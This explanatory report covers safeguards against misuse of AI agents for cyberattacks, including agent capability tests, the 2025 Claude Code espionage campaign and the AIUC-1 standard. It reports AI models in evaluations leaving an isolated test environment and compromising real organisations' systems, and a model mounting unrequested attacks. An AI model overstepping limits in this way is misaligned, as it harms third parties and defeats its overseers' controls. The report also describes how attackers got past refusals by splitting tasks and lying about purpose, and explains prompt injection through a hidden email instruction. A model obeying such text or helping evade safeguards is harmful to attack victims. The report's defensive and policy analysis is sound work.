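# Required safeguards against misuse of AI agents for cyberattacks

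## AI agents, cyber misuse and the vocabulary of controls

Safeguards against the misuse of AI agents for cyberattacks are measures that companies take to stop people from using a general-purpose AI system to break into computers without permission. They include technical measures, such as software that blocks suspicious commands, and organisational ones, such as checking who a customer is before unlocking certain functions. Private standards, certification schemes, laws and agreements between companies and governments require such measures, with requirements ranging from one broad sentence to a detailed list of settings and records.

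### What an agent adds to a model

An AI agent is an AI model plus the software and tools that let it take a series of actions toward a goal, such as running code or browsing the web. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal study of the European Union's AI Act, adds that agents do this with only limited human oversight. An agent works in a loop in which the model writes a command as text, the surrounding software runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. This loop is not specific to one kind of work. An agent that can repair a broken website can also run a network scanner, because both tasks are done through commands in a terminal.

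A chatbot can, at worst, give someone instructions for getting into a company's network. The person still has to find and run the tools, understand the errors and try something else when the first attempt fails, and an unskilled person is likely to get stuck. An agent does this work itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, reports that under their safety frameworks, its members typically watch for two abilities: giving people with little expertise significant help with a sophisticated attack, and carrying out an attack from start to finish with no human involved. A chatbot could conceivably have the first ability, but the second requires an agent. Once an agent can carry out attacks alone, the number of attacks no longer depends on how many skilled people are available to run them.

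Older safeguards are poorly suited to AI agents. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) argues that existing guardrails came from conversational AI, whereas an agent works through long campaigns and turns the model's text directly into commands. A filter that checks one message at a time may pass two hundred harmless-looking commands and miss the break-in they add up to. Similarly, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), connecting models to tools exposes risks that evaluators may miss when they test the model alone.

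### How capable agents are now

Agents improved very quickly at cyber tasks during 2026. In February the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete four times out of five, measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. On 1 December the institute published results from a harder simulated network in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

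The institute spent five months building a test network called Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The network follows many defensive best practices, and its builders did not deliberately add a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still broke into it in all 12 runs without human help, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of model usage; the medians were 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

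The conditions favoured the model. No security team was watching the simulated network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The institute also ran the test with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, so the result is closer to a measure of what the safeguards have to prevent, and does not show what a member of the public could do with the released product. In November, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* could still state that models cannot complete a whole attack on a well-defended target by themselves. After Zero Energy, that holds at most for targets whose defenders are monitoring and responding.

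Attacks outside the laboratory look more ordinary. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used agent software that security professionals had first built for authorised exercises, and ran it on cheap open models or on access from illegal resellers. The centre added that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The attackers gained speed, scale and persistence at lower cost.

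### Misuse, hijacking and uninstructed action

An agent can end up attacking a computer in three quite different ways, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others.

Cyber misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to prepare or carry out an unauthorised attack on computers or networks. In 2025, for example, attackers used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to run an espionage campaign. In cases of misuse, the agent follows the instructions of a user who intends harm.

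In agent hijacking, an outsider takes over someone else's agent, and the user is the victim. Suppose a company's agent sorts incoming email, and a stranger sends a message with a hidden line telling it to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. If the model treats that line as an instruction, the stranger controls an agent with access to the company's mailbox. This technique is usually called prompt injection. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, lists webpages, documents and the output of other tools as further places to hide such a line.

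Uninstructed action is a harmful act by an agent that neither its operator nor an attacker asked for. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an example from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of several models in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet. The models found a route, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), they were looking for solutions to the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model got into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case that its first search had missed.

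Many rules on "agent security" deal only with hijacking. This is understandable, since hijacking harms the company that deploys the agent, and that company will pay for protection. The review by Truong-Le and colleagues catalogues 452 safeguards, all from work on attacks against agents. A company could adopt many of them and still sell agent access to someone planning a cyberattack.

A single control can apply both to misuse and to attacks that nobody requested. For example, a classifier, meaning a separate model that scores inputs, outputs or whole sessions for signs of misuse, can block an attack command whether a user requested the attack or the model started it uninstructed. When the AI Security Institute tested whether GPT-6 Astra would mount attacks that nobody had requested, it first had to turn off the model's cyber classifiers because they might have blocked the attacks it was trying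 to count. The institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that the model attacked more often in these simulations than its predecessors did. This overlap is one reason some rules treat misuse and uninstructed action together.

### Dual use

A network scan sends connection requests to a range of addresses to learn which machines respond and what software they run. An administrator looking for forgotten servers on the company's network uses the same commands as an attacker looking for them on someone else's. Scanning is routine when the network's owner has permitted it, often as part of a penetration test, an attack the owner orders to find weaknesses. An unauthorised scan can be a crime, depending on the country and the purpose, and breaking in afterwards is a crime almost everywhere. Liability under the UK's Computer Misuse Act and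 the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depends far more on authorisation than on technique.

A skill or tool is dual use if it serves both defenders and attackers. Dual use makes safeguards hard to write because the agent usually cannot see whether the network's owner has given permission. That permission is in a contract or an email outside the session, so the agent has only the user's statement, and anyone can type "I own this network". OpenAI prohibits "destructive or unauthorized testing" even for customers with vetted access (less restricted cyber functions for users whose identity and purpose the company has checked). Vetting makes a false claim of permission riskier for the user, but the agent still cannot check whether a particular network's owner agreed.

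*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* compared how well AI agents attack and repair software in five software environments and found no stable pattern. Agents were better at attack in some cases and at repair in others, depending on the environment, system and type of weakness. There is therefore no obvious offensive skill that developers could remove from a model while keeping its ability to repair software. If a developer blocks all scans, administrators cannot use the model to check their own systems, but allowing all scans means trusting what users say about their purpose.

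### Who can see and stop what

Between a trained model and an action on somebody's network there are usually four parties, each with a partial view.

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer, which trains the model and usually serves it | Requests and replies on its own servers, and patterns across many accounts | The model's replies; whole accounts |
| Agent vendor, which builds a product on the model | The commands, files and tools that pass through its product | Particular tools; network access, if it hosts the agent |
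| Deployer, which puts the agent to work for staff or customers | Who the users are, what their job is, which systems the agent touches | Permissions and passwords; the agent as a whole |
| User, who gives the instructions | The purpose, and whether the network's owner agreed | Their own request |

One company can hold several of these roles, as Anthropic does when it both trains Claude and sells Claude Code. Gardhouse and colleagues write that when the roles are separate, developers generally have more expertise and money, while vendors and deployers know the setting. They conclude that developers cannot finish managing risk before release, because they cannot fully foresee risks that appear only when someone combines the model with certain tools in a certain setting. They still think developers should make some of the fixes, because a limit inside the model is more reliable than the same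 limit rebuilt by every downstream vendor.

In misuse, the attacker can occupy most of the chain, a weakness that matters much less for hijacking. Someone who rents model access under a false name and connects it to hacking tools is vendor, deployer and user at once, which leaves only the developer to notice. The developer can't notice either if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run them on their own machines, so rules that rely on a developer's monitoring cover only the models that run on that developer's servers. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones on cyber tasks by less than the six to ten months it had measured in 2025. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, concludes that a small set of closed models are no longer the only ones that can autonomously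 break into a weakly defended company network.

### From a requirement to a line in a log

A requirement states what a company must achieve. A control is a specific, checkable measure, technical or organisational, that meets the requirement. A safeguard is a control meant to prevent, detect or limit misuse. Evidence is what an auditor examines to decide whether the control exists and works.

Nobody can check the requirement "prevent use for cyberattacks" as it stands, because no document proves that an attack did not happen. The company first has to turn it into a control. For example, a classifier scores every agent session for signs of an unauthorised attack, the software halts any session above a set score, and an employee reviews the case within one working day. An auditor can then check the score setting and the log for a week of their choice. One log entry might record that at 14:02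 on Tuesday the classifier gave a session 0.94 out of 1, that the software cut the agent's network access in the same minute, and that a reviewer closed the account at 10:15 the next morning. If some entries show no reviewer, the control failed on those days, whatever the written policy says.

The log records that the classifier ran and that people responded to it, but not how many real attacks scored 0.3 and went through. To judge that, the auditor needs the results of a test in which people tried to find a bypass (also called a jailbreak), a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. Such tests are rarer than the number of proposed safeguards would suggest. Truong-Le and colleagues collected 660 pairings of an attack with a safeguard against it, and the safeguard had been directly assessed against that attack in only 278 of them. Their material concerns attacks on agents,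 but people probably propose more safeguards than they test in other fields too.

### Preventive, detective, containment and response controls

Controls also differ in when they act. Preventive controls act before any harm, as when a developer trains the model to refuse or a vendor checks a customer's identity before switching on a scanning tool. Detective controls, such as the classifier in the example, detect an attack under way. Containment limits how far an attack can get, for example by restricting the agent to a list of approved addresses or requiring a person's approval before it runs certain commands. Response comes afterwards and includes closing the account, warning the victim and keeping the records investigators will need. Truong-Le and colleagues divide response into "corrective" controls, which repair what the attacker changed, and "recovery" controls, such as revoking access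 and notifying those affected.

Containment is the control that differs most between hijacking and misuse. The standard measures are a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment for the agent) and narrow permissions. Both protect a deployer who wants protection, but an attacker who runs the agent on their own computer will give it every permission it can use. Against misuse, containment works mainly where the vendor hosts the agent and controls its connection to the outside world. Elsewhere, defenders have to rely more on prevention and detection.

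### Kinds of assurance

A company's claim that its controls work may be supported by self-declaration, audit, certification or regulatory supervision. In a self-declaration, the company states that it complies, and outsiders may never see the evidence. In an audit, someone examines the evidence against fixed criteria and reports what they found. The auditor may be an employee or an outside firm, which greatly affects how far the report can be trusted. In certification, a recognised body formally states that a defined system met a standard at a given time, normally based on an audit. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, works this way. Under regulatory supervision, a public authority has the legal power to demand information, order changes and impose penalties, whether or not the company has volunteered for any assessment.

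Real schemes mix these. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a voluntary code of practice, and regulators presume that a developer who follows the code complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that giving companies so much discretion, and letting industry help write the standards, could weaken the constraints on agents. They are not especially confident in supervision either, because it needs deep technical expertise that governments struggle to pay for.

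AI agents are especially hard to certify because the system an auditor examined may soon change. A vendor can replace the underlying model without changing the product's name. GPT-5.6 Sol never got into Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra got in every time. A vendor that switched from Sol to Astra would therefore have a far more dangerous tool to control, and earlier test results would be little help in judging whether the old controls still worked.

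## A worked case: the 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected attackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the main source on the campaign, labels the group GTG-1002 and identifies it as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most of the attempts failed, but Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

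### What the agent did and what people did

The attackers wrote their own software around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the software gave tasks to several instances of Claude, tracked progress and carried results from one stage to the next. The instances mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data they took by intelligence value. They worked mostly with free security programs that professional testers also use.

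Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made a few later decisions, such as whether to move from inspecting a network to breaking into it, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. Anthropic's shorter web summary puts the number of these decisions at "perhaps 4-6" per hacking campaign. In one sequence, from the first scan to a foothold inside the network, the agent worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

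The percentage covers work done during the attacks, so it seems to leave out much of the human effort. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hardest part was building the surrounding software, which people did. Klein thought the same campaign would have taken a team of about ten without the agent. The agent also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

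Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful requests. The attackers got around this by splitting the work into parts that looked harmless on their own and by misstating their purpose.

### How Anthropic found the campaign and what it changed

In November Anthropic wrote only that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) was among the reports that noted the missing detail at the time. A month later Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave Congress a fuller account under oath, which is printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

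According to Graham, Anthropic runs several automated detection systems, including classifiers and YARA rules (text and data patterns that security teams use to recognise known malicious material). Within two weeks of the first attack activity that Anthropic could confirm, one of these systems raised an alert and people investigated. Over the following ten days Anthropic closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also gave technical traces of the attack to partners, including other AI developers.

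Detection took two weeks, a long time when an agent can get into a network in an afternoon. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why it took so long. Graham answered that the attackers had hidden where their traffic came from, broken the attack into parts that looked benign, and deceived the model about the attack's purpose. In written testimony, Graham added that the attackers had spread the work over many accounts, each running separate instances of Claude against different targets.

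Anthropic says it then improved its cyber classifiers and widened its detection to cover this kind of attack. It also began prototyping early-warning systems for autonomous attacks and developing methods for investigating operations spread across many accounts. It did not estimate how much sooner the new measures would have caught GTG-1002.

### Doubts about the account

China's Foreign Ministry rejected the accusation. Its spokesperson Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the report and objected to "accusations made without evidence", The Star reported. The evidence Anthropic has described is largely circumstantial. The infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups, the targets matched known Chinese interests, and the operators kept office hours, took lunch breaks and stopped work on Chinese holidays. Klein said there was more evidence he could not disclose.

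Security researchers mostly complained instead that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, that other organisations can search for on their own systems, and companies that report an attack usually publish them. The researcher Kevin Beaumont raised this objection and added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and already detected by existing security products. A specialist who writes as djnn, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, complained that little in the report was verifiable. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

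Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs that have information-sharing agreements with it, and did not want to give them to the general public. That answers the charge that defenders got nothing, although outsiders still cannot check his account. Graham told Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques, so there is little left to argue about on novelty. Anthropic also had to correct its web summary, which first said that the agent had made thousands of requests per second. The company changed this the next day to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second".

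Some critics doubted that the attackers had got so much out of Claude. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group, quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, did not believe that attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. His doubt is reasonable, but the attackers had built elaborate software for the purpose, and Anthropic itself reported frequent errors. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked for details that would settle the matter and that anyone designing a safeguard would also want: how often people had to intervene, where the model made things up and how reliable its output was.

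Cases like this often depend on one organisation's account. The public tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported attacks since 2023 in which someone stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. Two or more independent publishers reported only 57 of them.

### Five places where a control could act

The attack's broad outline is clear enough to show where a safeguard could have taken effect. Anthropic was both the model developer and the agent vendor, and the attackers were the deployer.

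| Place | What there was to see | Who could see it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | One ordinary security task and a false account of its purpose | Model developer | Everything before and after |
| Whole session | Steps building from inspection to theft; fast work with little human input | Model developer and agent vendor | Work done in other sessions |
| Account | Days of activity against organisations with no obvious link to the customer | Model developer and agent vendor | Work done under other accounts |
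| Patterns across accounts | Similar work against about 30 organisations; related infrastructure | Model developer | Work done with other companies' models |
| Tools and network access | Scanners and password crackers; connections to other people's networks | Agent vendor, in part; deployer, in full | Little, but here the deployer was the attacker |

A filter on single requests fails here because the harm came from their combination. Suppose a classifier blocks any request that scores above 0.9 out of 1. A request to list the services running on a server might score 0.2, because nearly everyone who sends it is doing legitimate work. Fifty such requests would all pass, because the classifier doesn't combine their scores. Lowering the limit enough to stop the attackers would also stop most administrators. Magaziner suggested at the hearing that any request to find weaknesses should raise an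 instant flag. That could work if the flag prompts a closer look at the rest of the session without blocking the request.

The session as a whole shows much more, because few administrators scan a network, break in, try one password after another and then sort a database by its value to an intelligence service. Some useful signals do not depend on the content of the requests, so a user cannot change them by lying about their purpose. Anthropic used the rate of requests, and the large amount of data going in compared with the small amount of text coming out, to infer that the agent was working largely on its own. But honest customers also run fast agents, and an authorised penetration test can look much like a real attack until the data theft begins, so someone would still have to review the alerts. In this campaign, the attackers' own software also held the overall plan and combined results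 from several sessions, so the whole attack may not have appeared in any single session.

Unlike a classifier, an account reviewer can question the customer. A firm that tests other companies' security can name its clients and show its contracts. A customer targeting several unrelated organisations without a contract for any of them would need to explain why. GTG-1002 weakened this check by using many accounts, each of which showed only part of the work.

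Only the developer could put those parts together. The attackers' hidden network made their traffic hard to trace, but Graham testified that technical evidence from the same network later helped Anthropic identify the group. Still, the developer can see only what happens on its own servers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model, and warns that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. If a group maps networks with one company's model and writes its attack code with another's, neither company can see the full pattern unless they share what they find.

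Controls on tools and network access would have been the most direct safeguards, but in this case they were the hardest to apply. Anthropic could have halted the agent by stopping Claude from replying. It could not cut the connection between the attackers' machines and their victims, as a vendor hosting the agent could have. The victims could see the traffic arriving, so Beaumont's remark about existing detections applies to them.

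When the vendor and the developer are separate companies, the developer may receive requests from all the vendor's customers through a single account. The developer can then easily miss an attacker among those customers, and the vendor may have nobody looking for one.

### Misuse cases from 2026

Later cases repeat much of the 2025 pattern. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. In the tracker, AI reportedly carried out attack work itself in 13 of the 80 attacks listed for 2025 and 79 of the 177 listed for 2026 up to mid-November. These are counts of published reports, so some of the rise may come from companies looking harder.

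The closest match is a group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007. Its members spoke Chinese and were probably based in Changsha, and two were undergraduates. They targeted about fifty organisations. They took student data from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. A lead agent divided the work among many others running in parallel. The group saved its target lists and stolen passwords so that the next session could continue the work. A filter that checks requests one at a time would again have received only fragments of the operation. Anthropic does not mention whether the group also misstated its purpose.

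GTG-10007 also used Claude to search security products for unknown weaknesses, and tested what it found on copies of those products in its own lab. This work sent no traffic to any victim, so until the group used its findings, Claude's developer was the only outside party that could have noticed.

Another case shows how an attacker can get past checks on accounts. In spring 2026 a single French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks, and gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist did not need an account, because they used API keys (the secret codes that identify a customer's software to the developer) that other organisations had accidentally left exposed online. They rotated between the keys so that their requests mixed with those of the real owners. The work was divided among several agents, much as in the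 2025 campaign, but this way of hiding is different and probably better. An identity check would not reveal the attacker, because each account belongs to a genuine customer. Cancelling the stolen key would be enough to cut off the attacker's access to an account, while closing the account would punish a victim.

The key's owner is also a deployer and could notice usage or charges that its staff cannot explain, though this can take a while. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one stolen key to run attacks for about three weeks.

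All the cyber misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found none on its Fable and Mythos models, which carry stronger cyber safeguards. That is encouraging, but the report can only include misuse that Anthropic detected.

Later attacks may not need even the few human decisions made in the 2025 campaign. In November 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that Russian-speaking hackers had used a system called exploit_agent to run what it considers the first fully automated AI cyberattack (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). When an attack doesn't pause for human approval, a developer has less time to step in between the first scan and the theft. Google also found that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that are easy to notice, which helps defenders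 if they are monitoring the network.

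## What the AIUC-1 standard requires

Anthropic's improvements after the 2025 campaign protect only its own models and products. Many other companies sell agents, and customers can rarely judge from outside how well these companies guard against misuse. AIUC-1, a private standard that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025, addresses this problem by setting requirements for AI agents. A company that wants a certificate has an accredited auditor check whether it meets the requirements. The standard is voluntary, and companies can combine it with insurance for their agents, according to *New Framework Support* (2026), an announcement by Drata, which sells compliance software.

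The standard is still new, and Zeltser, a security executive who has written about compliance certifications for years, expects it to take several cycles to settle as auditors compete and buyers learn what to ask. But it is gaining institutional support. In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, joined AIUC in offering a certification for AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026).

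### Six domains and 49 requirements

AIUC-1 groups its requirements into six domains. Each requirement has a code made of the domain's letter and a three-digit number, so F001 is the first requirement in domain F. The counts below come from *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, a listing of the January 2026 edition by the AI testing company LatticeFlow.

| Domain | Requirements | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
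| A. Data and privacy | 7 | Leaks of personal data, customer data and trade secrets |
| B. Security | 9 | Attacks on the agent, such as prompt injection |
| C. Safety | 12 | Harmful, offensive or off-topic output |
| D. Reliability | 4 | Invented facts and tool calls that exceed the agent's remit |
| E. Accountability | 15 | Policies, named owners, records and plans for failures |
| F. Society | 2 | Use of the agent for cyberattacks, or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats |

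Most of these requirements protect the company that runs the agent and that company's customers. Society, the smallest domain, is the only one mainly about harm to outsiders. F001, "Prevent AI cyber misuse", is the only requirement that mentions users carrying out cyberattacks with the agent. F002 covers catastrophic misuse.

The standard also has more specific controls below the requirements. LatticeFlow calls the requirements themselves "controls", so counts on different websites may refer to different levels. LatticeFlow lists 49 requirements for January 2026, while Adversis' *Navigate 51 Requirements Across 6 Principles*, an unofficial index, lists 51. LatticeFlow's numbering skips E007 and E014, which would account for the difference. AIUC probably removed them or merged them into other requirements, and the index still follows the older list.

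Every requirement is either mandatory or optional. For example, all seven in the data domain are mandatory, according to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose writer belongs to the standard's consortium. A company does not have to meet every requirement for every agent. It fills in a questionnaire with its auditor to decide which ones apply, according to *What is AIUC-1* by CompliancePoint, a compliance consultancy. An internal agent that sees little data has to meet fewer requirements than a customer service agent with access to sensitive records.

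The amount of data an agent can see matters for data leaks, but it is a poor guide to how useful the agent would be to an attacker. A coding agent with a terminal and an internet connection could help someone break into a network without accessing any customer records. The questionnaire also covers what the agent can do, so a careful auditor can take this into account.

### The wording of F001

F001 is one sentence long, and its wording differs between two published versions. CompliancePoint's version requires a company to "implement or document guardrails" against misuse for cyberattacks and exploitation, so a company could apparently comply by describing guardrails that someone else runs. LatticeFlow's version requires the company to ensure that guardrails "are implemented and documented", so the guardrails must exist and the company must have a record of them.

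The two lists contain the same 49 requirements in the same order, so they probably follow the same edition. LatticeFlow has clearly reworded the standard, because all its entries begin with "Ensure that". It also seems to have replaced "or" with "and" throughout, so its version is less likely to be the original.

| Requirement | CompliancePoint | LatticeFlow |
|---|---|---|
| A004, leaks of trade secrets | "safeguards or technical controls" | "technical safeguards and controls" |
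| A007, copying of protected works | "safeguards and technical controls" | "technical safeguards and controls" |
| C003, harmful outputs | "safeguards or technical controls" | "safeguards and technical controls" |
| D003, tool calls | "safeguards or technical controls" | "safeguards and technical controls" |
| F001, cyber misuse | "implement or document guardrails" | "guardrails are implemented and documented" |

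C004, C005 and D001 follow the same pattern as C003, and F002 follows the same pattern as F001. CompliancePoint uses "and" in A007, so it does not simply prefer "or". "Implement or document" is very probably AIUC's own wording, because someone copying the standard would likely reproduce a mixture of the two words, while someone tidying it up would likely use "and" throughout.

LatticeFlow's version of F001 also requires guardrails that "detect and prevent" misuse, while CompliancePoint's has only "prevent". The same difference appears in several other requirements, including those on leaks of personal data and invented facts, so LatticeFlow probably added "detect" too. The difference matters. Prevention failed in the 2025 espionage campaign, and Anthropic stopped the attackers because it detected them.

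In either version, the sentence does not specify whether a guardrail should look at single requests, whole sessions or accounts, how much misuse it should stop, or how quickly anyone should respond. It also does not distinguish an attack from an authorised penetration test, a distinction that a company selling testing agents to security teams would need. Such details would naturally belong in the controls below the requirement. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report whose lead author works at AIUC, recommends "prescriptive AI agent standards" similar to those of Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to manage the hazards of electricity. F001's one sentence states a goal and is less prescriptive than the standards the report recommends.

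### What follows if a vendor may document someone else's guardrails

A small company selling a coding agent that runs on a large developer's model could build its own classifier for attack requests. The phrase "or document" appears to allow the company to instead give the auditor a file describing how the developer trains the model to refuse, scores sessions for misuse and closes suspicious accounts.

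There is a good case for allowing this. It fits the view of Gardhouse and colleagues that developers should build some limits into the model itself. If F001 forced each vendor to add a second filter, many would probably buy the cheapest one that satisfied the auditor, and that filter might block honest administrators more often than attackers.

The developer's guardrails may not work in the vendor's product as described. Developers do not protect all their models equally. Anthropic's Fable models, for instance, have stronger cyber safeguards than its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so a file describing "Anthropic's safeguards" in general would be of little use. If the vendor's customers all share one account with the developer, monitoring is also weaker, and closing that account would cut off every customer.

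The worst case is a vendor that runs an open-weight model on its own servers, because the developer monitors nothing and the only guardrail the vendor can describe is the model's training to refuse. F001 does not distinguish this vendor from one that uses a closely monitored model, even though the vendor with the open-weight model has much less to document. A sensible auditor would ask that vendor to implement a safeguard of its own.

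A description can also go out of date when the vendor replaces the underlying model. E004 requires the vendor to document which changes need formal approval and to record each approval, but the vendor decides which changes to list. A well-run vendor would include a change of model and update its F001 file at the same time.

E006 requires vendors to examine the companies that provide their models. According to LatticeFlow, this examination covers data handling, protection of personal information, security measures and regulatory compliance. Safeguards against misuse are not on the list. An auditor could count them as security measures, but most people would take that phrase to mean protection of the supplier's own systems. A vendor might therefore rely on the developer's guardrails under F001 without having to check under E006 whether they work.

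A useful file would contain statements that an auditor can check. It would name the exact model and version, list the developer's safeguards that are active for this vendor, and state whether the developer can tell the vendor's customers apart. It would also name the employee who receives the developer's warnings, so that the auditor could ask to see the last warning and what the employee did about it.

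Implementing guardrails also does not guarantee that they will prevent misuse. Anthropic would probably have met F001 under either wording in September 2025, and the espionage campaign still went ahead.

### Other requirements that do part of the work

Several other requirements can stop or expose part of an attack, although AIUC seems to have written most of them for other risks.

B005 is the requirement closest to F001. It requires automated filters that block "malicious or policy-violating inputs" before the model processes them. If the vendor's policy prohibits unauthorised attacks, the filters should block a plain request for one, but they can miss an attack that the user has split into harmless-looking requests. B002 requires monitoring for adversarial inputs and prompt injection. This monitoring should catch a user who pastes in a known bypass, but it may not catch one who falsely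 claims to work for a security firm, because the text of that claim is not unusual.

B006 restricts the agent to actions that fit its context and declared objectives, and D003 is meant to stop tool calls that carry out unauthorised actions or reach restricted information. How much these requirements help depends almost entirely on the product. A hotel's booking agent needs a calendar and a way to send confirmations. If the hotel gives it nothing else, it can't scan a network for a user who asks. A coding agent has a terminal because its users are paying for one, and running a scanner there may be well within its intended scope.

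How far D003 prevents misuse also depends on what "unauthorized" means. The wording suggests actions that the company running the agent has not allowed. If an auditor took it to include actions that the target network's owner has not allowed, D003 would become a strong rule against misuse. The vendor would then need to check the owner's permission before switching on scanning tools, for example by asking for a signed contract or proof of control over the target's internet domain. The published wording does not require such a check.

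B007 and E010 are about the people who use the agent. B007 requires the company to control who has access and administrator rights, and E010 requires a policy on permitted and prohibited uses. Both work well for a company that gives an agent to its own staff, because it knows its employees, can remove their access, and can discipline someone who uses the agent to attack a competitor. LatticeFlow's version of E010 refers to a policy "across the organization", which suggests that AIUC had staff in mind.

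Access controls do less to prevent misuse when a vendor sells to the public, because an attacker who signs up and pays has a valid login. B007 does not mention checking a customer's identity or purpose. The activist who used stolen API keys in 2026 would also have passed an ordinary access check. An acceptable use policy at least gives the vendor clear grounds for closing an account, if the policy applies to customers and somebody looks for violations.

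C007 requires an alerting system that flags high-risk outputs for a person to review. Under C001, each company writes its own list of risks, including risks from tool calls, based on how people use its product. That list determines which outputs count as high-risk, so a vendor that lists only insults and bad medical advice would not get alerts about commands that attack other people's systems.

E015 requires logs of what the agent did and produced, "to support incident investigation" among other purposes. Anthropic probably could not have traced the 2025 attackers' accounts without logs, although logs do not stop an attack. For investigating misuse, logs should ideally link each action to a customer and a target so that an investigator can search across accounts. The wording of E015 does not require this, and it requires logs only "where permitted", because privacy law or a contract may limit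 what a vendor can keep.

The biggest gap is in the response to an attack. E001, E002 and E003 require written plans for privacy and security breaches, harmful outputs that seriously harm customers, and invented facts that cost customers a lot of money. When someone uses an agent to steal from a third party, the victim is usually not a customer, and the vendor's own systems may be untouched. A vendor could have all three plans but no procedure for warning the victim, preserving evidence or telling the model developer. The E001 plan already has to include notification, so the vendor could extend it to cover such cases, but the wording does not clearly require this.

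### Outside testing

Six requirements in the January 2026 edition call for tests by qualified third parties. The tests cover adversarial inputs (B001), harmful outputs (C010), off-topic outputs (C011), other outputs the company itself lists as high-risk (C012), invented facts (D002) and tool calls (D004). All except B001 specify a test at least every three months. The standard requires no such test for F001 or F002.

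*AIUC-1 Explained*, published by Mindgard, a company that sells adversarial testing, lists security, safety and reliability as the domains that require such testing and cannot be satisfied by documentation alone. It does not include the society domain. The standard therefore does not require anyone to test whether a coding agent will help break into a computer system, although it does require an outside tester to check every quarter whether a customer service agent invents refund policies.

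AIUC may have had practical reasons. Testing for cyber misuse requires specialists and a simulated network, and for a vendor that relies on a large developer's model, it would largely repeat the developer's own tests. But the vendor adds instructions, tools and memory, and any of these could weaken a safeguard that worked when the developer tested the model alone.

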